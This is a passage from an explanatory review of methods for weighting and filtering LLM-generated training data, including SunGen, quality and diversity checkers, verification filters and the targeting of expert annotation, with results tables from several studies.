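5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for 50 rounds in total.

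The second set contains wrong labels too, so an ordinary loss could reward the student for reproducing them. SunGen therefore uses a noise-robust loss in step 3. For one example, it is

loss = c × (1 − p)

where p is the probability that the student gives to the example's label and c is a constant. With two categories, the loss for one label and the loss for the other always add up to c. If a random share r of the labels are wrong, and L is the average loss that correct labels would give, the measured loss is

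(1 − r)L + r(c − L) = rc + (1 − 2r)L

If fewer than half the labels are wrong, a student that lowers the measured loss also lowers L. This is not true of the ordinary loss, −log p. Gao and colleagues still used the ordinary loss in the inner loop, because neural networks are hard to train on the robust loss.

The proof also assumes that some set of weights would make the synthetic data match real data, which is impossible if the generator never writes some kind of text found in real data. The method would also be less effective against an error that the generator always makes, since the error would appear in both synthetic sets.

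The table shows accuracy for an LSTM, a small, older type of network, trained on 200,000 synthetic examples per task.

| Task | Human-labelled | Synthetic, equal weights | Synthetic, SunGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 84.6 | 71.5 | 84.1 |
| SST-2 film-review sentences | 76.3 | 74.9 | 84.6 |
| Yelp reviews | 91.3 | 85.0 | 89.1 |
| News topics | 90.6 | 73.3 | 79.8 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 98.3 | 67.0 | 72.1 |
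| Average of all eight tasks | 86.9 | 74.4 | 81.6 |

SunGen matched or beat human-labelled data on some sentiment tasks but fell far short of it on topic tasks. The comparison on SST-2 is unequal because the human-labelled set had only 6,900 examples. For DistilBERT, a small encoder model already trained on a large body of text, SunGen raised the average from 83.2 to 86.0, still well below the 92.3 reached with human labels. Pretrained students seem to be less sensitive to wrong labels, so they have less to gain from removing them.

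Simpler filters did worse. Removing examples on which the student had low confidence raised the LSTM's accuracy on IMDb from 71.5 to 80.0, but lowered it from 80.5 to 70.4 on Amazon reviews and from 85.0 to 76.9 on Yelp.

The noise rates help to explain this. Measured against a larger model trained on human labels, about 24% of the IMDb examples were mislabelled, but only about 6% of the Amazon and Yelp ones. When few labels are wrong, many low-confidence examples are correct but difficult, and removing them takes hard cases out of the student's training data. By the same measure, the examples that SunGen favoured on Amazon and Yelp were slightly less accurate than the full set, but they were more varied.

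### Weights from a few hundred real examples

SunGen's weights come entirely from synthetic data. Kuo, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM-Generated Data Are Equal*, used 200 to 400 real examples to set the weights, which also made the calculation cheaper. They trained one model on the real examples (the quality checker) and another on the synthetic ones (the diversity checker). Each synthetic example then received the weight

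weight = quality checker's probability for the label / diversity checker's probability for the label

Here are three synthetic notes with invented numbers:

| Synthetic note | Quality checker | Diversity checker | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase, right label | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Unusual phrase, right label | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| Common phrase, wrong label | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.13 |

The example with the unusual phrase gets the most weight because its label looks right and the other synthetic notes don't already cover the phrase. But a wrongly labelled example can get a weight of 1, about the same as a good example, if both checkers give the wrong label a probability of 0.10.

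Kuo and colleagues also tested a version that uses the student as the diversity checker, so the weights change as the student learns. GPT-3.5 wrote the synthetic examples, and the students were BERT models. The table shows accuracy.

| Training data | Financial sentiment | Irony in tweets | Whether two sentences mean the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small real set | 78.1 | 62.5 | 73.2 |
| Synthetic, equal weights | 77.4 | 76.9 | 72.0 |
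| Synthetic, SunGen | 80.5 | 79.0 | 71.7 |
| Synthetic, fixed weights | 82.1 | 81.9 | 75.8 |
| Synthetic, changing weights | 82.7 | 78.4 | 75.8 |
| Full real set | 84.7 | 68.8 | 80.9 |

With equal weights, thousands of synthetic examples were slightly less useful than a few hundred real ones on two of the three tasks. The changing weights closed about 70% of the gap to the full real set on financial sentiment and about 40% on the sentence pairs. On irony, synthetic data was already more useful, as in the 2023 study by Li, Zhu and colleagues.

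The main comparison does not include a student model trained on the synthetic set and the small real set together. In another study, adding 100 real examples to synthetic data helped on all six tasks, so combining the two sets might have produced some of the gain without any weighting. The method also assumes that synthetic and real texts are alike and that only the relationship between text and label differs. That may be roughly true of short financial sentences, but it was not true of the synthetic hospital notes.

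### Weighting methods since 2025

Recent work treats filtering and weighting as one problem. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) points out that selecting examples is the same as giving each one a weight of 0 or 1. *DataFlex* (2026) notes that early weighting methods suited moderate-sized classification tasks, and that scoring every example requires a lot of computation as models and datasets grow.

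Two newer methods use real examples to estimate how each synthetic one would affect training. *Let Training Guide Selection* (2026) repeats this estimate as the student trains, using gradients, which show how an example would change the student's weights. It needs no separate verifier or validation set. In a large advertising system, adding all the synthetic data to the real data made results worse, while adding only the selected data made them better.

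*Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection* (2026) distinguishes whether an example's text covers something the student needs to learn from whether its answer is good enough to learn from. A single score can conflate the two. The method first shortlists examples by their estimated effect on a small set of labelled real examples. It then repeatedly picks the shortlisted example that adds most to those already chosen, which also discourages near-duplicates.

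Weights can also draw on private data without anyone collecting it. *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (2025) weighted synthetic examples for a phone keyboard that corrects typing errors. A small model, trained on users' devices with privacy protections, helped set the weights between 0.01 and 2, so that examples closer to real use counted more. A group of hospitals could in principle do something similar with notes they cannot share.

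Learned weights do not always distinguish correct labels from wrong ones. *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification* (2025) weighted machine labels on five datasets. On four of them, the weights were clearly higher for correct labels than for wrong ones. On the fifth, IMDb film reviews, the weights separated the two poorly. IMDb was also the only dataset on which the method did not beat the language models themselves.

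### Why trials of filtering disagree

Some trials found that filtering helped a great deal, and others found almost no benefit.

In *An empirical study of validating synthetic data for formula generation*, Singh, Kanade and colleagues (2024) collected 7,833 formulas from real spreadsheets and had GPT-4 describe each one in words. They then trained student models to write the formula from the description. To check each description, GPT-4 wrote a Python program from it without seeing the formula. The researchers kept the 4,095 examples in which the program and the formula gave the same results. They tested the student models on 139 spreadsheet tasks from the Stack Overflow forum, scoring the chance that at least one of five attempts worked.

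Chan, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for LLMs*, tested a stricter check. Llama 3.1 70B answered questions by writing database queries, and the researchers removed every answer that did not match the known correct one. Training Llama 2 7B on the filtered set brought no significant gain over training it on the unfiltered one, whether the filtered set was smaller or the same size.

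Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation*, studied questions about pictures. GPT-4o wrote the examples and then rated them from 1 to 3. The researchers added only those rated 3 to a large existing training set for LLaVA, a model that takes both pictures and text.

Puri, Spring and colleagues (2020), in *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data*, tested round-trip consistency filtering on two sets of questions that a GPT-2 model wrote about Wikipedia passages. People had chosen the answers for one set, and a model had chosen them for the other.

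| Trial | Share removed | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, GPT-4 as student | 48% | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Singh and colleagues, Mistral 7B as student | 48% | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Ben Melech Stan and colleagues, general-knowledge questions | 29% | 58.8 | 63.3 |
| Ben Melech Stan and colleagues, science questions | 29% | 72.2 | 73.0 |
| Puri and colleagues, model-chosen answers | 59% | 79.1 | 86.3 |
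| Puri and colleagues, human-chosen answers | 43% | 83.4 | 84.0 |

The paper's text gives 63.3, but its results table gives 61.5, which would cut that gain from 4.5 points to 2.7. The spreadsheet scores are also uncertain, because a change of 0.02 represents only about three tasks.

The noise rate explains part of the pattern. In Puri and colleagues' study, filtering added seven points when a model had chosen the answers, but less than one when people had. The model's answers probably produced more bad pairs. SunGen likewise improved results more on IMDb, where 24% of the labels were wrong, than on Amazon or Yelp.

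However, noise does not explain the database result. Llama 3.1 70B answered only 77% of that dataset's test questions correctly, so many of its training answers were probably wrong too. Chan and colleagues suggest that a student can still learn from a stronger model's wrong answers. A faulty query may use the right tables and most of the right conditions, whereas a wrong category label contains nothing correct. The spreadsheet study offers some support for this, as Phi-2, the smallest student, improved from 0.02 to 0.05 when trained only on descriptions that had failed the Python check, although some of those were probably correct.

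The difference between the two sets of picture questions may be due to whether GPT-4o was checking another model's work. For the general-knowledge questions, GPT-4o wrote a description, a question and an answer, and another model, FLUX, drew the picture, so GPT-4o could catch FLUX's mistakes when it rated the finished example. The science questions used existing pictures, so GPT-4o was checking only its own work. People who rated a sample of the generated examples also found more mismatches between the descriptions and the pictures than between the descriptions and the questions.

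But even a perfect check can remove useful variety. Llama never gave a correct answer to about 10% of the database questions, so filtering removed those questions. The Python check removed every example of 27 of the 122 spreadsheet functions. In Puri and colleagues' study, filtering the questions that had human-chosen answers lowered the score of a weaker student, BERT-Large, from 79.0 to 76.5. When the researchers generated two questions per answer before filtering, BERT-Large's score rose to 81.7.

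Checking against known answers also works only for questions that already have them. Chan and colleagues could verify new answers to existing questions, but not answers to new questions. With 1,000 original questions and 100,000 synthetic examples, a student model trained on new questions still scored 72.5%, compared with 63.0% for one trained on the less varied set of new answers to the original questions.

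### What a computer can check in specialised fields

Programming and mathematics often allow automatic checks, but someone still has to supply the test. In *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026) had a language model write computer tasks together with programs that test whether a solution works. They did not generate reference solutions, because people would have had to check them. If the model misinterprets a task, its test may accept a wrong solution or reject a right one.

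In medicine, law and telecommunications, a computer can usually check only part of an answer. It can confirm that a diagnosis code exists, that a quoted section appears in a statute, or that a network setting is within its permitted range, but not that the code fits the patient or that the section resolves the client's problem.

A judge model can go further, but its judgements depend on the material it receives. In the German law study, Bashir and colleagues gave the model the text of the statute but no court decisions, so it could not check how courts apply the statute. It could only remove questions, not add any that the generator had missed.

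A model's scores can also differ sharply from people's preferences. Bi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *AutoSynth*, built a system that designs its own process for generating teaching material, guided by scores from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. They compared this process with one that a senior education researcher designed, and trained a student model on 1,000 examples from each.

| Task and process | Human time | Automatic score (out of 5) | Comparisons won with human raters |
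|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining mathematics, automatic | 30 minutes | 4.25 | 40.5% |
| Explaining mathematics, expert | 5 hours | 4.18 | 98.5% |
| Planning lessons, automatic | 30 minutes | 4.82 | 51.1% |
| Planning lessons, expert | 7 hours | 4.75 | 95.5% |

The automatic scores slightly favoured the system, while people overwhelmingly preferred the expert's version. A team that relied on the automatic scores would have chosen the wrong data. However, the test used only ten questions per task, and human preference doesn't prove accuracy either, since one of the lessons printed in the paper from the expert's version contains what the researchers call a critical error.

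### Spending limited expert time

If only an expert can judge the examples, one good use of the expert's time is to estimate how many are wrong before anyone builds a filter. If a doctor checks 100 examples chosen at random and finds 20 errors, the true error rate is probably between 12% and 28%, so a good filter could help considerably. If the doctor finds only two or three errors, a filter might remove more good examples than bad ones. Checking some of the examples a filter rejects would show whether it is discarding rare or difficult cases.

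The expert can then correct the examples the student is likely to learn most from. *Learning Word-Level Explanations of Text Reuse in Latin Literature with Little Annotation* (Schelb, Wittweiler and Revellio, 2026) tested this on a task that requires specialist knowledge. When one Latin author borrows from another, the model has to link each borrowed word to its source and identify whether the later author copied it, changed its ending or replaced it.

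The researchers first trained the model on synthetic pairs of passages, which a program had made by applying known changes to Latin text. The model then labelled real pairs and ranked them by the share of words whose links it predicted with low confidence. An annotator would correct the pairs at the top of the list, and the researchers would train the model again.

With 200 pairs chosen in this way, the model performed as well as one trained on every annotated pair. It had already learned the basic task from the synthetic pairs, so it mainly had to learn the annotators' conventions from the corrections, such as which spelling variants count as copies. The experiment was a simulation using existing annotations, which the annotators had produced by correcting a model's suggestions in the same way. This may have made the method look better than it would on a new project.

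Lu and Smith used a model's own uncertainty to choose which machine labels to replace, and found that it is not always a good guide. Errors that the model makes confidently every time can't be found this way, so a project also needs to check some labels at random.

Experts can also label groups of similar texts at once. *Backprompting* (2025) used this approach for synthetic data about health advice. A program sorted the texts into clusters, people labelled only the text at the centre of each cluster, and the other texts in the cluster received the same label. With 10,000 texts in 200 clusters, an expert would make only 200 judgements, but a single mistake could give about 50 texts the same wrong label.
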